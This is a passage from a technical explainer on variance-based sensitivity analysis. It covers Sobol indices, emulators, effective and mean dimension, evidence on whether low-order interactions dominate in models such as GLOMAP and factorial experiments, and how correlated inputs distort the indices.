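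The method assumes that effects within a group do not cancel. Analysts try to ensure this by defining "high" as whichever setting raises the output, which requires knowing the direction of every effect in advance. Suppose the example were Y = 3x1 + x2 + x1x3. With x1 at −1, raising x2 adds 2 and raising x3 subtracts 2, so raising both leaves Y unchanged and the analyst discards two inputs that matter. Swapping the labels of x3 does not help, because the direction of its effect depends on the sign of x1.

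It can be hard to guess whether increasing a simulator's input will raise or lower its output. In GLOMAP, vapours from vegetation make existing particles grow large enough for cloud droplets to form on them. But Lee and colleagues point out that more vapour can also reduce the number of particles this large, because the existing particles then have more surface area, which suppresses the formation of new ones.

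### Fitting an emulator

Once the list of inputs is short enough, the analyst fits an emulator, a fast statistical approximation to the simulator, and uses it to compute the indices. Analysts usually choose the training runs by Latin hypercube sampling.

The most common emulator in these studies is a Gaussian process. It combines a regression with a correction based on nearby runs:

prediction at x = h(x)ᵀβ + t(x)ᵀA⁻¹(y − Hβ)

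The first part, h(x)ᵀβ, is an ordinary regression on the inputs. The vector y − Hβ contains the amounts by which the training runs differ from that regression. The matrix A contains the correlations between training runs, and t(x) contains the correlations between the new point and each training run. The correlation is usually exp(−Σ ψ_i d_i²), where d_i is the distance between two points along input i. The fitted value of ψ_i is large if the output changes quickly with input i and near zero if the output hardly changes with it.

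If there is only one training run, its output is 2 above the regression, and its correlation with the new point is 0.5, the emulator adds a correction of 1 to the regression's prediction. If the correlation is zero, it adds nothing. At a training point, the prediction equals the simulator's output and the emulator's stated uncertainty is zero. That uncertainty grows with distance from the training runs. The method assumes that the output varies smoothly, and Lee and colleagues warn that their emulator cannot handle sudden jumps.

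There are two ways to get Sobol indices from a fitted Gaussian process. One is to treat the emulator as the simulator and sample it as heavily as necessary, since each prediction takes almost no computation. The other uses the form of the correlation function. Svenson and colleagues show that, if the regression part is a constant, the prediction is a constant plus a sum of products whose factors each depend on only one input. Averaging over any group of inputs then requires only one-dimensional integrals, so the variances can be calculated without any sampling. In their test with known indices, Bayesian versions of this approach estimated both the main and total effects well.

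An emulator also lets analysts revise their assumptions about the inputs without rerunning the model. Lee and colleagues, for example, can sample theirs over a narrower range if experts later decide that a GLOMAP parameter is less uncertain than they thought. *Connecting the forward problem to the inverse problem in uncertainty quantification* (2026) uses indices computed from a machine-learning emulator of an Earth system model to choose the observations that would most reduce uncertainty in the model's parameters.

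### Polynomial chaos and truncated expansions

A polynomial chaos expansion is an emulator made of polynomials, chosen so that any two of them are uncorrelated under the input distribution and each has variance 1. The analyst estimates their coefficients from the runs, for example by least squares. The expansion's variance is the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the constant. S_i is the share of that sum from terms that contain only x_i, and T_i is the share from all terms that contain x_i. For independent, fair ±1 inputs, the polynomials are the inputs themselves and their products, so Y = 3x1 + 2x2 + x1x3 is already a polynomial chaos expansion. Its squared coefficients are 9, 4 and 1, which sum to 14, so S_1 = 9/14 and T_1 = 10/14.

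ACME's *Uncertainty Quantification Framework* samples a land model's parameters, runs the model on each sample, fits a polynomial to each output and computes the Sobol indices from that polynomial. *k-eμlator* (2024) applies the same method in cosmology, to an emulator of how matter clusters under a hypothetical form of dark energy, and finds that the two parameters describing the dark energy have the most influence.

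Polynomials quickly become too large to fit. With 28 inputs, a full second-degree polynomial has 435 coefficients, of which 378 belong to products of two inputs, and a third-degree polynomial has 4,495. Ordinary least squares cannot estimate either from 168 runs. Keeping only the constant, the inputs and their squares leaves 57 coefficients, which can be estimated from 168 runs, but the emulator then cannot represent interactions. The usual compromise is a method that sets most of the pair coefficients to zero and keeps the few that the data support.

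Analysts can also truncate the ANOVA decomposition, whatever kind of function represents each term. They keep the constant, the single-input terms and the pair terms, and drop everything of higher order. Many authors call this a high-dimensional model representation. With 30 inputs, it has 466 terms instead of about a billion. If the retained terms are estimated perfectly, the remaining mean squared error equals the variance of the dropped terms.

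The test function that Sun and colleagues used shows how much that can be. It is a product of ten factors, one per input, and each factor varies either strongly or weakly. The interaction shares in the middle column come from Sun and colleagues, and the last column follows from the function's formula.

| Strongly variable factors | Variance from all interactions | Variance missed by keeping only single and pair terms |
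|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 0.04% |
| 2 | 17% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 49% | 14% |
| 10 | 80% | 50% |

An approximation that leaves out interactions among three or more inputs is nearly exact when a few inputs dominate, even if those inputs interact noticeably. It fails when many inputs of similar strength are multiplied together.

Engineers also use emulators whose terms are selected automatically. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) uses the Preston–Tonks–Wallace model, which predicts a metal's strength under rapid deformation, as its worked example. It calculates the indices from an emulator built from splines (smoothly joined pieces of polynomials) and fitted to 1,000 runs. The review recommends Sobol indices only to modellers who can run their model enough times to build an accurate emulator.

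### Two studies of a global aerosol model

Lee and colleagues wanted to know why estimates of cloud condensation nuclei, the particles on which cloud droplets form, are so uncertain. Six aerosol modellers and a statistician chose 37 uncertain parameters and agreed on a range for each that was highly likely to include the true value. Lee and colleagues then eliminated nine parameters after a preliminary analysis that used an emulator and five months of simulations. Of the remaining 28, ten describe physical and chemical processes, 14 emissions, and four how the model represents particle sizes.

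The group made 168 training runs, six per parameter, and 84 more for validation. They fitted a separate Gaussian process for every month and every one of the 8,192 grid cells at about the height of cloud base, nearly 100,000 emulators. Sampling the emulators showed that varying the parameters produces a standard deviation of about 30 per cent of the mean over some oceans and 40 to 100 per cent over most land and at high latitudes. The most important parameter, averaged over the globe, was the rate at which the larger of these particles settle out of the air near the surface. The experts had given that rate one of the widest ranges, from a tenth to ten times its standard value.

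In most grid cells, more than 90 per cent of the validation runs fell within the emulator's 95 per cent interval. Lee and colleagues also report that the emulator's uncertainty was less than 10 per cent of the standard deviation caused by the parameters. They calculated this from 10,000 functions drawn from the emulator, so the figure depends on the smoothness assumption. In a few places the emulator predicted negative numbers of particles, but they judged these cases too localised to affect the sensitivity results.

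Interactions generally made up less than 20 per cent of the variance, a smaller share than in the group's earlier study of eight parameters. Lee and colleagues reason that the same interactions must still occur but make up a smaller share of a larger total variance. The emulator may also explain part of the drop, because 28 parameters form 378 pairs, compared with 28 pairs for eight parameters, and 168 runs contain little information about so many.

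In the same year, Carslaw, Lee and colleagues, in *Large contribution of natural aerosols to uncertainty in indirect forcing*, used the same 28 parameters to study how far pollution has cooled the climate by making clouds brighter. They ran the model twice at each of 168 parameter settings, once with 1750 emissions and once with 2000 emissions, for a total of 336 runs. The output, the difference in the Earth's radiation balance between the two years, averaged −1.16 watts per square metre with a standard deviation of 0.22.

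Natural emissions accounted for 45 per cent of the variance in the annual mean, human emissions for 34 per cent and aerosol processes for 19 per cent. These are main effects, so interactions accounted for only about 2 per cent. In individual months, interactions generally accounted for less than 10 per cent. The emulator of the annual mean had an r² of 0.94 on 84 validation runs.

Natural emissions have a large share, even though nearly all of them were the same in both years, because clouds in the cleaner air of 1750 respond more strongly to additional particles. When the output is cloud brightness, this is an interaction between natural emissions and the amount of pollution. It becomes a main effect of natural emissions only because Carslaw and colleagues chose the difference between the two years as their output.

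### Can an emulator hide the interactions it is meant to measure?

The unexplained 6 per cent in the Carslaw study is three times the estimated share of interactions. It could come from badly fitted main effects or from interactions that the emulator missed. Emulators generally have this problem of circularity, because analysts use them to measure interactions but can build them from few runs only by assuming that the simulator is smooth or has few high-order terms.

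Suppose an analyst fits an additive emulator to the simulator in the running example and obtains 3x1 + 2x2. The emulator's first-order indices are 9/13 and 4/13. They sum to 1, so the simulator appears to have no interactions and x3 appears irrelevant. More samples from the emulator will give the same result. New runs of the simulator reveal the error, because every prediction is off by 1 in one direction or the other. The mean squared error is therefore 1, or 7.1 per cent of the simulator's variance, which is the share of the missing interaction.

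A Gaussian process can represent interactions of any order, but far from its training runs its predictions revert to its underlying regression. Lee and colleagues used a regression that is linear in the 28 parameters and therefore has no interactions. The 28 parameters have 268 million combinations of high and low settings, and nearly all of these are far from any of the 168 runs. A shortage of runs therefore tends to make the simulator look more additive than it is.

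Validation runs limit how large the hidden part can be. Let ε be the emulator's mean squared error on new runs, divided by the variance of the simulator's output. The error is itself a function of the inputs with its own ANOVA decomposition, and the variances of its terms cannot add up to more than the mean squared error. If the emulator contains no terms above pairs, all the higher-order terms of the simulator end up in the error, so their share of the variance is at most ε. If the emulator does contain interactions, the limit is

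√(true interaction share) ≤ √(emulator's interaction share) + √ε

with both shares measured relative to the simulator's variance. Taking ε = 0.06 and an emulator share of 0.02 for the Carslaw study gives (0.141 + 0.245)² = 0.149. Interactions could therefore account for up to about 15 per cent of the variance in the worst case, where all the error consists of interactions with the same shape as those already in the emulator. If the errors are unrelated to the predictions, the two shares simply add and the limit is about 8 per cent. Main effects dominate this output either way, although the estimate of 2 per cent for interactions is much less secure.

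The calculation depends on validation runs that represent the whole input distribution. In the design that Lee and colleagues describe, 28 of the 84 validation runs lie close to training runs, where the emulator is most accurate, so the error elsewhere is probably larger. An r² calculated as a squared correlation also ignores any constant offset or scaling error, so the mean squared error is a safer measure.

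Rare events are harder to rule out. If a region fills 1 per cent of the input space, there is a 43 per cent chance that none of 84 random validation runs will fall in it. A jump of five standard deviations in the output there can add about a quarter to the variance, and the validation would miss it. Saltelli's earlier example of chemical reactions that become explosive only at particular combinations of inputs is of this kind.

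Modellers have no simple rule for choosing the number of training runs in advance. *A simple emulator that enables interpretation of parameter-output relationships* (2024) notes that climate ensembles are typically small relative to their number of parameters, and that modellers cannot easily tell how an emulator's performance depends on ensemble size. They can, however, refit the emulator on half the runs and compare the results. If the interaction share is higher with all the runs, the emulator fitted to half of them probably missed some interactions, and the full one may too.

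Modellers can also arrange some of the validation runs in pairs that differ in a single input. Jansen's formula then estimates that input's total-effect index from the simulator runs alone, without the emulator. If the differences in output are roughly normally distributed, 42 pairs (84 runs) estimate one such index with a standard error of about 22 per cent of its value. Repeating this for 28 parameters would take too many runs, but it is practical for one or two whose interactions are in doubt.

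## Do low-order terms usually dominate?

An analyst who drops every term with more than two inputs, or who fits an emulator to 168 runs of a model with 28 inputs, assumes that terms with one or two inputs account for most of the variance. Many modellers treat this assumption as a general fact about models. To test it, they need a measure of how many inputs act together in a given function.

### Effective dimension

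In *Valuation of mortgage-backed securities using Brownian bridges to reduce effective dimension* (1997), Caflisch, Morokoff and Owen studied financial calculations with up to 360 inputs. Later authors take two definitions from this paper, and *High-Dimensional Quasi-Monte Carlo via Combinatorial Discrepancy* (2025) restates them with a threshold of 99 per cent. Let u be a set of inputs, |u| its size, and S_u the Sobol index of its term.

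- **Superposition sense:** the smallest s for which the terms with |u| ≤ s have indices that sum to at least 0.99.
- **Truncation sense:** the smallest t for which the terms that contain only inputs from the first t have indices that sum to at least 0.99.

The running example, Y = 3x1 + 2x2 + x1x3, has indices of 0.643 for x1, 0.286 for x2 and 0.071 for the pair x1 and x3. Its effective dimension depends on the definition, the threshold and, under the truncation definition, the order in which the analyst lists the inputs.

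| Definition | At 90% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition | 1 | 2 |
| Truncation, order x1, x2, x3 | 2 | 3 |
| Truncation, order x3, x1, x2 | 3 | 3 |

The two senses can give very different values. A sum of 100 equally important inputs has a superposition dimension of 1 and a truncation dimension of 99. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) links the truncation sense to the idea that few inputs matter, and the superposition sense to the idea that low-order interactions dominate. *A Generalized ANOVA Dimensional Decomposition for Dependent Probability Measures* (2014) considers the superposition sense more useful for truly high-dimensional problems, because every input contributes to them and no small subset is enough.

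The threshold also limits the error from dropping the higher-order terms, since the mean squared error equals the variance of those terms. At a 99 per cent threshold, the typical error can still be 10 per cent of the output's standard deviation, and at 90 per cent it can be 32 per cent.

### The mean dimension

A threshold ignores everything about the variance beyond it. The mean dimension instead averages the orders of all the terms, weighted by their share of the variance:

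ν = Σ |u| S_u

If we draw a term at random with probability equal to its Sobol index, the mean dimension is the expected number of inputs in that term, and the superposition dimension is the 99th percentile of that number. In the example, the mean dimension is ν = 1 × 9/14 + 1 × 4/14 + 2 × 1/14 = 15/14, or about 1.07.

Liu and Owen (2006), in *Estimating mean dimensionality of analysis of variance decompositions*, published the identity that makes this quantity practical. A term with |u| inputs appears in |u| of the total-effect indices, so

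Σ T_i = Σ |u| S_u = ν.

An analyst therefore needs only 20 indices to find the mean dimension of a model with 20 inputs.

The mean dimension ν also limits how much of the variance can come from interactions. A term with more than r inputs exceeds the minimum order of 1 by at least r, so all such terms together account for at most (ν − 1)/r of the variance. If ν = 1.2, interactions account for at most 20 per cent of the variance, and terms with three or more inputs account for at most 10 per cent.

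A low mean dimension does not guarantee a low superposition dimension at a strict threshold. Suppose 98 per cent of the variance is additive and the other 2 per cent comes from a single interaction among 50 inputs. The mean dimension is then 0.98 + 0.02 × 50 = 1.98. The superposition dimension is 1 at a 90 per cent threshold but 50 at 99 per cent.

### Evidence from finance and chemistry

The value of a mortgage-backed security is an average over possible future interest rates. With one random number per month for 30 years, the calculation has 360 inputs. Practitioners reported that quasi-random sampling substantially improved on ordinary random sampling here, although it should not help much judging by its error bound. The bound is proportional to (log N)^k / N for k inputs and N runs, and with k = 360 and N = 1,000 the logarithmic factor has more than 300 digits. The usual explanation is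 that the functions have a low effective dimension, so the points only need to be evenly spread in a few inputs at a time.

Some of that low dimension comes from how the analyst constructs the inputs. For the average level of a random walk over 360 months, if the inputs are the monthly steps in order, the first 283 are needed to reach 99 per cent of the variance. The Brownian bridge used by Caflisch and colleagues builds the same walk differently. Its first random number sets the final level, the second sets the midpoint given the final level, the next two set the quarter points, and so on. The first input then accounts for 75 per cent of the variance, the first two for 94 per cent and the first six for 99 per cent. *The importance of being scrambled* (2022) likewise notes that analysts can sometimes obtain a low truncation dimension by redesigning the sampling.

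The average in this illustration is a weighted sum of independent inputs under both constructions, so its superposition dimension is always 1. The Brownian bridge reduced the number of inputs that matter, but there were no interactions to remove. Success with quasi-random points is therefore only indirect evidence about interactions, since it can occur either because few inputs matter or because low-order terms dominate.

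Chemists and engineers have more direct experience, because they build approximations that omit high-order terms. Herschel Rabitz and co-authors, who developed such truncated expansions for chemistry from the late 1990s, argued that only low-order terms have a significant effect on the output in most well-defined physical systems. *Perfectly matched layers for the Boltzmann equation* (2023), an engineering paper that uses this approach, says that truncation often gives an excellent approximation. *Fast Hyperbolic Wavelet Regression meets ANOVA* (2021) states that the superposition dimension is low in many real-world problems, but that the user has to know it in advance or guess it.

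These reports describe the experience of people who use the method, and nobody in this literature seems to have counted failed attempts. A modeller whose second-order expansion predicts badly will probably switch to another emulator without writing a paper about it.

### A survey of factorial experiments

The best counts come from physical experiments. Xiang Li, Nandan Sudarsanam and Daniel Frey collected published experiments that had tried every combination of two settings of each factor (the experimenters' word for an input). These full factorial designs give an estimate of every interaction of every order, without assuming that any are zero. *System Regularities in Design of Experiments and Their Application* (Li, 2006) describes the collection, which contains 46 experiments with three to seven factors each and 113 measured responses in total. More than 90 per cent of the responses come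 from experiments with three or four factors.

| Effects | Possible | Active | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main effects | 410 | 170 | 41% | 37–46% |
| Two-factor interactions | 569 | 63 | 11% | 9–14% |
| Three-factor interactions | 383 | 26 | 6.8% | 4.5–9.8% |
| Four-factor interactions | 141 | 4 | 2.8% | 0.8–7.1% |

"Active" means an effect was too large to be noise according to Lenth's method, which estimates the noise from the smaller effects in the same experiment. The median main effect was about four times as large as the median two-factor interaction, which was more than twice the size of the median three-factor interaction. Many individual interactions were still larger than the median main effect.

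These rates support low-order dominance for small systems, but the support is weaker for large ones because the number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of factors. With four factors, the chance of at least one active two- or three-factor interaction is already about 62 per cent if the interactions occur independently. Li extrapolates to 12 factors and expects about 22 active interactions, with roughly twice as many three-factor interactions as two-factor ones.

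The median sizes give a crude estimate of how much variance comes from interactions. In a two-level design, an effect's variance is proportional to its square, so a typical main effect contributes 16 times as much variance as a typical pair, and a pair about four times as much as a triple. If a typical pair contributes one unit, four factors have 64 units from main effects, 6 from pairs and 1 from triples, so interactions account for 10 per cent of the total. With twelve factors, the figures are 192, 66 and 55, and the interaction share rises to 39 per cent. The calculation ignores the few very large effects and assumes that typical sizes stay the same as factors are added. The second assumption may well be wrong, since Lee and colleagues found a smaller interaction share with 28 aerosol parameters than with eight.

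One experiment in the collection measured how seven factors affect the drag in a disengaged clutch that runs in oil. Five of the seven main effects were active, as were nine of the 21 pairwise interactions and seven of the 35 three-way interactions. Squaring the published effect sizes shows that the nine active pairwise interactions have a quarter as much variance as all the main effects together, so the main effects account for at most 80 per cent of the total. The largest pairwise interaction is between rotation speed and oil viscosity, the two factors with the largest main effects.

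Experimenters call this last pattern heredity. In Li's data, a two-factor interaction was active 33 per cent of the time when both its factors had active main effects, 4.5 per cent when only one did, and 0.48 per cent when neither did. Inputs that matter only in combination, like the two chemical elements in Sobol's example, therefore appear to be rare in engineering experiments. Statisticians build these regularities into their methods. For example, *Functionally Induced Priors for the Analysis of Experiments* (Joseph and Delaney, 2006) uses priors in which low-order effects tend to be larger and interactions tend to involve factors that have main effects.

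A later survey found higher rates but the same ordering. In *A Meta Analysis of Response Surface Designs*, Weese, Ockuly and colleagues randomly sampled 134 papers, with 263 responses, from about 24,000 search results. The papers used designs that can detect both curvature and two-factor interactions. By an ordinary significance test, 58 per cent of main effects, 45 per cent of quadratic effects and 21 per cent of two-factor interactions were active. Correcting for the number of tests lowered these figures to 52, 38 and 16 per cent. A quadratic effect involves only one input, so it belongs to the first-order part of the ANOVA decomposition. The survey therefore suggests that departures from a straight line are more often curvature than interaction.

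Neither sample is a random draw from all systems. Li points out that experimenters usually run a full factorial only after a cheaper experiment has eliminated the unimportant factors, which could inflate all the rates. If that first experiment tested only main effects, it would also have removed factors that act purely through interactions, making heredity look stronger than it is. Lenth's method adds another bias because it assumes that most effects are negligible. In an experiment with many real interactions, it would set the significance threshold too high and classify some of them as noise. Weese and colleagues warn that researchers may not publish unsuccessful experiments.

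### Why narrow ranges favour single-input terms

There is a mathematical reason to expect low-order terms to dominate in many smooth models. Write each input as its central value plus h × z_i, where z_i has a mean of zero and a fixed spread, and h sets the width of the range. For small h, a Taylor expansion gives

f ≈ constant + h Σ a_i z_i + h² (½ Σ b_ii z_i² + Σ b_ij z_i z_j)

The last sum runs over pairs, a_i is the slope of f along input i at the centre, and b_ij measures how much that slope changes with input j. The main effect of input i is proportional in size to h, so its variance is proportional to h². The variance of a pair term is proportional to h⁴, and that of a three-input term to h⁶. Halving every range therefore divides the ratio of pair variance to main-effect variance by four.

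If the inputs of the running example are ±h instead of ±1, the three variances are 9h², 4h² and h⁴, so the interaction share is h²/(13 + h²).

| h | Share of variance from the interaction |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9% |
| 1 | 7.1% |
| 2 | 24% |
| 5 | 66% |

The formula for Y is the same in every row, so whether low-order terms dominate depends on the input ranges as well as the model. An analyst who studies small uncertainties around a well-known state will find more additivity than one who explores the full physically possible range.

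The argument fails if the slopes at the centre are zero. Engineers often centre an analysis on a design they have already optimised, and at an optimum every a_i is zero. The largest remaining terms are the squares and the pairs, whose variances both scale as h⁴, so narrowing the ranges no longer increases the single-input terms' share of the variance. For example, x1x3 with both inputs centred on zero is a pure interaction however small h becomes. The number of inputs also matters, because k inputs form k(k − 1)/2 pairs. With a few hundred inputs, the pair terms can together outweigh the main effects even when each one is tiny.

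Mathematicians have used smoothness to guarantee that low-order terms dominate in some classes of functions. *Effective dimension of some weighted pre-Sobolev spaces with dominating mixed partial derivatives* (2017) considers the class of all functions below a certain limit on roughness, which has low effective dimension if none of those functions can have a meaningfully large variance from its high-dimensional terms. But the limit applies to mixed derivatives, which describe how the effect of one input changes with others, so the guarantee comes close to assuming that interactions are weak. It helps modellers who know bounds on those derivatives, but few users of large simulators do.

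An input with only two settings has no range that can be narrowed in this way. Switching off a component of a neural network is a change of fixed size, and the Taylor argument gives no reason to think the change is small.

### Products, thresholds and parity

Products of many factors can have strong interactions even when each factor varies only a little. For a product of independent factors with means μ_j and variances σ_j², Hoyt and Owen give the mean dimension as

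ν = Σ r_j / (1 − Π(1 − r_j)), where r_j = σ_j² / (μ_j² + σ_j²).

The table applies this formula to identical factors. The second column gives each factor's standard deviation as a percentage of its mean.

| Factors | Spread of each | First-order share | Mean dimension | Superposition dimension at 90% / 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 96% | 1.05 | 1 / 2 |
| 100 | 10% | 59% | 1.57 | 3 / 4 |
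| 10 | 50% | 30% | 2.24 | 4 / 5 |
| 10 | 100% | 1% | 5.00 | 7 / 9 |

A second-order expansion works almost perfectly in cases like the first row. The second row has ten times as many factors, each as well known as those in the first, and pair terms are no longer enough to meet even the looser threshold.

Thresholds are a different problem, because a jump does not look smooth over any range that contains it, even a narrow one. In *Mean Dimension of Ridge Functions*, Hoyt and Owen study functions of a single weighted sum of normally distributed inputs. If the function has a bounded slope, its mean dimension stays bounded however many inputs there are. If the function jumps and no small group of inputs dominates the sum, its mean dimension can grow as the square root of the number of inputs.

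The simplest such function returns 1 if the sum of d equally weighted inputs is positive and 0 otherwise. Its mean dimension can be calculated from Jansen's formula, because redrawing one input changes the output only when the sum is close enough to zero for its sign to flip. The mean dimension is 2.9 for 10 inputs, 9.0 for 100 and 90 for 10,000, but the first-order share stays at about 64 per cent. With many inputs, pairs contribute almost nothing, triples contribute about 10 per cent, and the rest is spread so thinly over higher orders that reaching 90 per cent of the variance requires interactions among up to about 25 inputs. A large first-order share therefore does not imply that pairs supply most of the remaining variance.

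A kink in a function raises its mean dimension much less than a jump does. Liu and Owen showed that the minimum of d independent inputs, each uniform between 0 and 1, has a mean dimension of 2(d + 1)/(d + 3). This equals 1.2 for two inputs and stays below 2 for any number of inputs, even though the output always depends on which input is smallest.

Parity is the extreme case. It is the product of k inputs that are each +1 or −1 with equal chance, so it equals +1 when the number of negative inputs is even and −1 when it is odd. Learning any k − 1 of the inputs leaves the output as uncertain as before, so all the variance lies in the single term that contains every input, and the mean dimension is k. Physical simulators rarely compute functions like this, but digital circuits that check data for errors do.

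### Models whose third-order terms fall short

Puy, Beneventano and colleagues (2022), in *Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates*, accept that low-order effects generally dominate. They write that a model's number of inputs is usually much larger than its truncation dimension, which is much larger than its superposition dimension. But several of the models they analyse need terms of at least the fourth order to reach 99 per cent of the variance.

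Their first case is PSACOIN Level 0, a model from the 1980s with ten uncertain inputs. It follows radioactive material as it leaks from a waste repository into a surrounding buffer, moves through rock and reaches people through drinking water. Puy and colleagues computed the indices at each stage. For the truncation sense, they counted the inputs with a total-effect index above 0.05, a simpler rule that does not depend on the inputs' order.

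| Stage | Influential inputs | Superposition dimension at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Waste | 1 | 1 |
| Buffer | 2 | 2 |
| Rock | 5 | at least 4 |
| Drinking water | 6 | at least 4 |

The output's standard deviation relative to its mean also rose from stage to stage, most between the buffer and the rock. Puy and colleagues conclude that regulators should set limits on the radioactivity that leaves the buffer, which the model can predict fairly well, rather than on the dose people eventually receive.

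The second case estimates how much water farmers withdraw to irrigate wheat. About 50 equations can be used to calculate one intermediate quantity, the evaporation from a reference crop, and the results of two of the most popular can differ by a factor of two or more. With either of those two equations, the superposition dimension was 1 for the reference crop, 1 for wheat and 2 for the water withdrawn. When Puy and colleagues added an input that chose between the two equations at random, the dimensions rose to 2, 2 and 3. A switch between equations should create interactions, because an input that appears in only one equation has an effect only when the switch selects that equation.

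The third case compares three models of how COVID-19 spreads. The simplest divides people into groups such as susceptible, infected and recovered, and assumes that immunity fades. Its superposition dimension was 2 for all five groups that the models share. Adding vaccination raised this to 3. A more detailed version with several vaccination strategies needed at least fourth-order terms for four of the five groups.

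In all three cases the dimension rose when the modellers added a stage or a process. Feeding one calculation into another can create interactions even if the first has none. For example, the sum 3x1 + 2x2 is additive, but if both inputs are ±1 and the next stage squares the sum, the result is 13 + 12x1x2. Squaring therefore reduces the first-order share of the variance from 100 per cent to zero.

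This is good evidence that a superposition dimension of 2 is not a safe default for long chains of calculations. It is weaker evidence that low-order terms don't dominate. Puy and colleagues estimated no index above the third order. They inferred a dimension of at least 4 wherever the indices up to the third order summed to less than 0.99, so the missing variance could be 2 per cent or 50 per cent. Pair and triple indices are also harder to estimate than totals, so sampling error could push a sum near 0.99 above or below that threshold.

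Puy and colleagues' broader claim, that a higher effective dimension makes a model's output more uncertain, does not hold in every case either. The simplest epidemic model and the one with vaccination had almost identical output variance, despite their different dimensions. Puy and colleagues also tested the claim on more than two million randomly built functions, and uncertainty tended to rise as they activated higher-order interactions. But they activated each interaction by adding a term to the function, and adding terms usually increases variance whatever their order.

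### Which models and outputs enter the evidence

Analysts can compute indices of every order only for models that run quickly and have few inputs, and the crude calculation from Li's data suggests that such models have the least room for interactions. For slow models, analysts rely on emulators, which tend to hide interactions when runs are scarce. Both practices bias published results towards low-order dominance. Some selection favours interactions instead. Puy and colleagues chose models that gain stages or processes, and for one of their simulations they weighted the coefficients of a standard test function to make it less additive.

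The choice of output probably matters as much as the choice of model. In the study by Carslaw and colleagues, interactions accounted for a larger share of the variance in individual months than in the annual mean. Transforming the output can also change whether low-order terms dominate. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the logarithm of every function in the product table above has a mean dimension of exactly 1. But a transformation does not always reduce interactions. When Li took the logarithm of the drag in the clutch experiment, the number of active pairs rose from nine to 12.

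Low-order terms usually account for a smaller share of the variance when the output is an event instead of a quantity. Suppose a regulator asks only whether Y in the running example is above zero. This is true in three of the eight runs, those in which x1 is +1 and at least one of x2 and x3 is also +1. The indices of this yes-or-no output differ markedly from those of Y.

| Output | First-order share | Pairs | Triple | Mean dimension | Superposition dimension at 90% / 99% |
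|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of Y | 92.9% | 7.1% | 0 | 1.07 | 1 / 2 |
| Whether Y > 0 | 73.3% | 20.0% | 6.7% | 1.33 | 2 / 3 |

Some disagreements about dominance come down to the threshold. Caflisch and colleagues set the threshold at 99 per cent, which Puy and colleagues follow, while *Learning multivariate functions with low-dimensional structures using polynomial bases* (2019) lets the user choose it. Carslaw and colleagues estimate that main effects account for about 98 per cent of the variance in the annual mean, so their model is one-dimensional at a 90 per cent threshold but needs interactions at 99 per cent. Analysts can avoid the ambiguity by reporting the cumulative share of variance up to each order, for example 73, 93 and 100 per cent for whether Y exceeds zero. Readers can then apply the threshold that suits their purpose.

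## When do the indices mislead?

The shares of variance in the earlier sections assume independent inputs, but real inputs are often related. Hot summers tend to be dry, for example, so a modeller uncertain about both temperature and rainfall should not vary them independently. The formulas for S_i and T_i still produce numbers, but those numbers no longer divide the variance into separate parts.

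### An additive function with two correlated inputs

Without its interaction, the running example is Y = 3x1 + 2x2, where each input is +1 or −1 with equal chance. If x1 and x2 agree in three quarters of the runs, their correlation is 0.5. The variance of Y is then 9 + 4 + 6 = 19, where the 6 comes from the correlation.

Knowing x1 now changes the expected value of x2 to ½x1, so E[Y | x1] = 3x1 + x1 = 4x1. This has a variance of 16, so S1 = 16/19. The total-effect index measures the share of variance that remains once x2 is known. Knowing x2 reduces the variance of x1 to 0.75, so T1 = 9 × 0.75/19 = 6.75/19. The table gives the results for three correlations.

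| Correlation | S1 | S2 | S1 + S2 | T1 | T2 | T1 + T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.692 | 0.308 | 1 | 0.692 | 0.308 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.842 | 0.645 | 1.487 | 0.355 | 0.158 | 0.513 |
| −0.5 | 0.571 | 0.036 | 0.607 | 0.964 | 0.429 | 1.393 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the first-order indices sum to more than 1 because both include the variance that the inputs share. Each total-effect index is below the first-order index of the same input, which is impossible with independent inputs. The total-effect indices sum to 0.513, which can't be a mean dimension, since every term has at least one input and the mean must therefore be at least 1.

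The negative correlation is more misleading because the indices look normal. The first-order indices sum to 0.607, so an analyst who reads them in the usual way would conclude that interactions account for 39 per cent of the variance, even though the function has no interactions.

Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, derive the same formulas for two normally distributed inputs. They also consider a model that returns X1 and ignores X2. If the inputs have a correlation of 0.9, then S2 = 0.81 and T2 = 0. Measuring X2 would remove 81 per cent of the uncertainty about the output, but changing X2 in the model would not change the output. Total-effect indices can also make influential inputs look unimportant. If the two inputs are always equal, both have a total-effect index of zero because each is known once the other is, but fixing both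 would remove all the variance.

### Combinations that never occur

Unlike the table, the two-matrix design does not use the true joint distribution of the inputs, because it copies one column from B into A, which breaks any link between that input and the others. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, give a minimal example in which the only possible values of (x1, x2) are (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). When x1 is 1, x2 must be 0, so the analyst cannot hold x1 fixed and pick a new value for x2.

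Suppose those three settings are equally likely and the simulator computes x1 + x2 + 10x1x2. The last term is zero at all three, so the output is additive there. An analyst who draws the two inputs independently will put one run in nine at (1, 1), where the output is 12 instead of 0 or 1. Interactions then appear to account for 37 per cent of the variance. With a real simulator, such a run might also crash or return a number with no physical meaning. Resampling the components of a neural network separately carries a similar risk, because their activations are correlated.

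### Conditional indices and generalised decompositions

The simplest remedy is to treat each set of correlated inputs as one input. If the sets are independent of each other, their indices have the usual meaning, but the analyst learns nothing about the individual inputs within a set.

In 2012, Sergei Kucherenko and co-authors proposed estimating S_i and T_i for individual inputs by drawing the remaining inputs from their conditional distribution. This avoids impossible combinations of inputs, but the analyst has to know these distributions and be able to sample from them. The resulting indices are those in the table above, so they still do not separate interaction from dependence.

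*Non-parametric methods for global sensitivity analysis of model output with dependent inputs* separates an input's independent contribution from the part it shares with other inputs. Each input gets four indices: a first-order and a total index that include its dependence on the others, and a second pair that excludes it. If the inputs in the example were normally distributed with a correlation of −0.5, both indices of x1 would be 0.571 with the dependence included and 0.964 without it. The first-order and total indices are equal in each pair, so the false sign of interaction disappears. The method requires a separate transformation of all the inputs for each input, which Iooss and Prieur call rather cumbersome.

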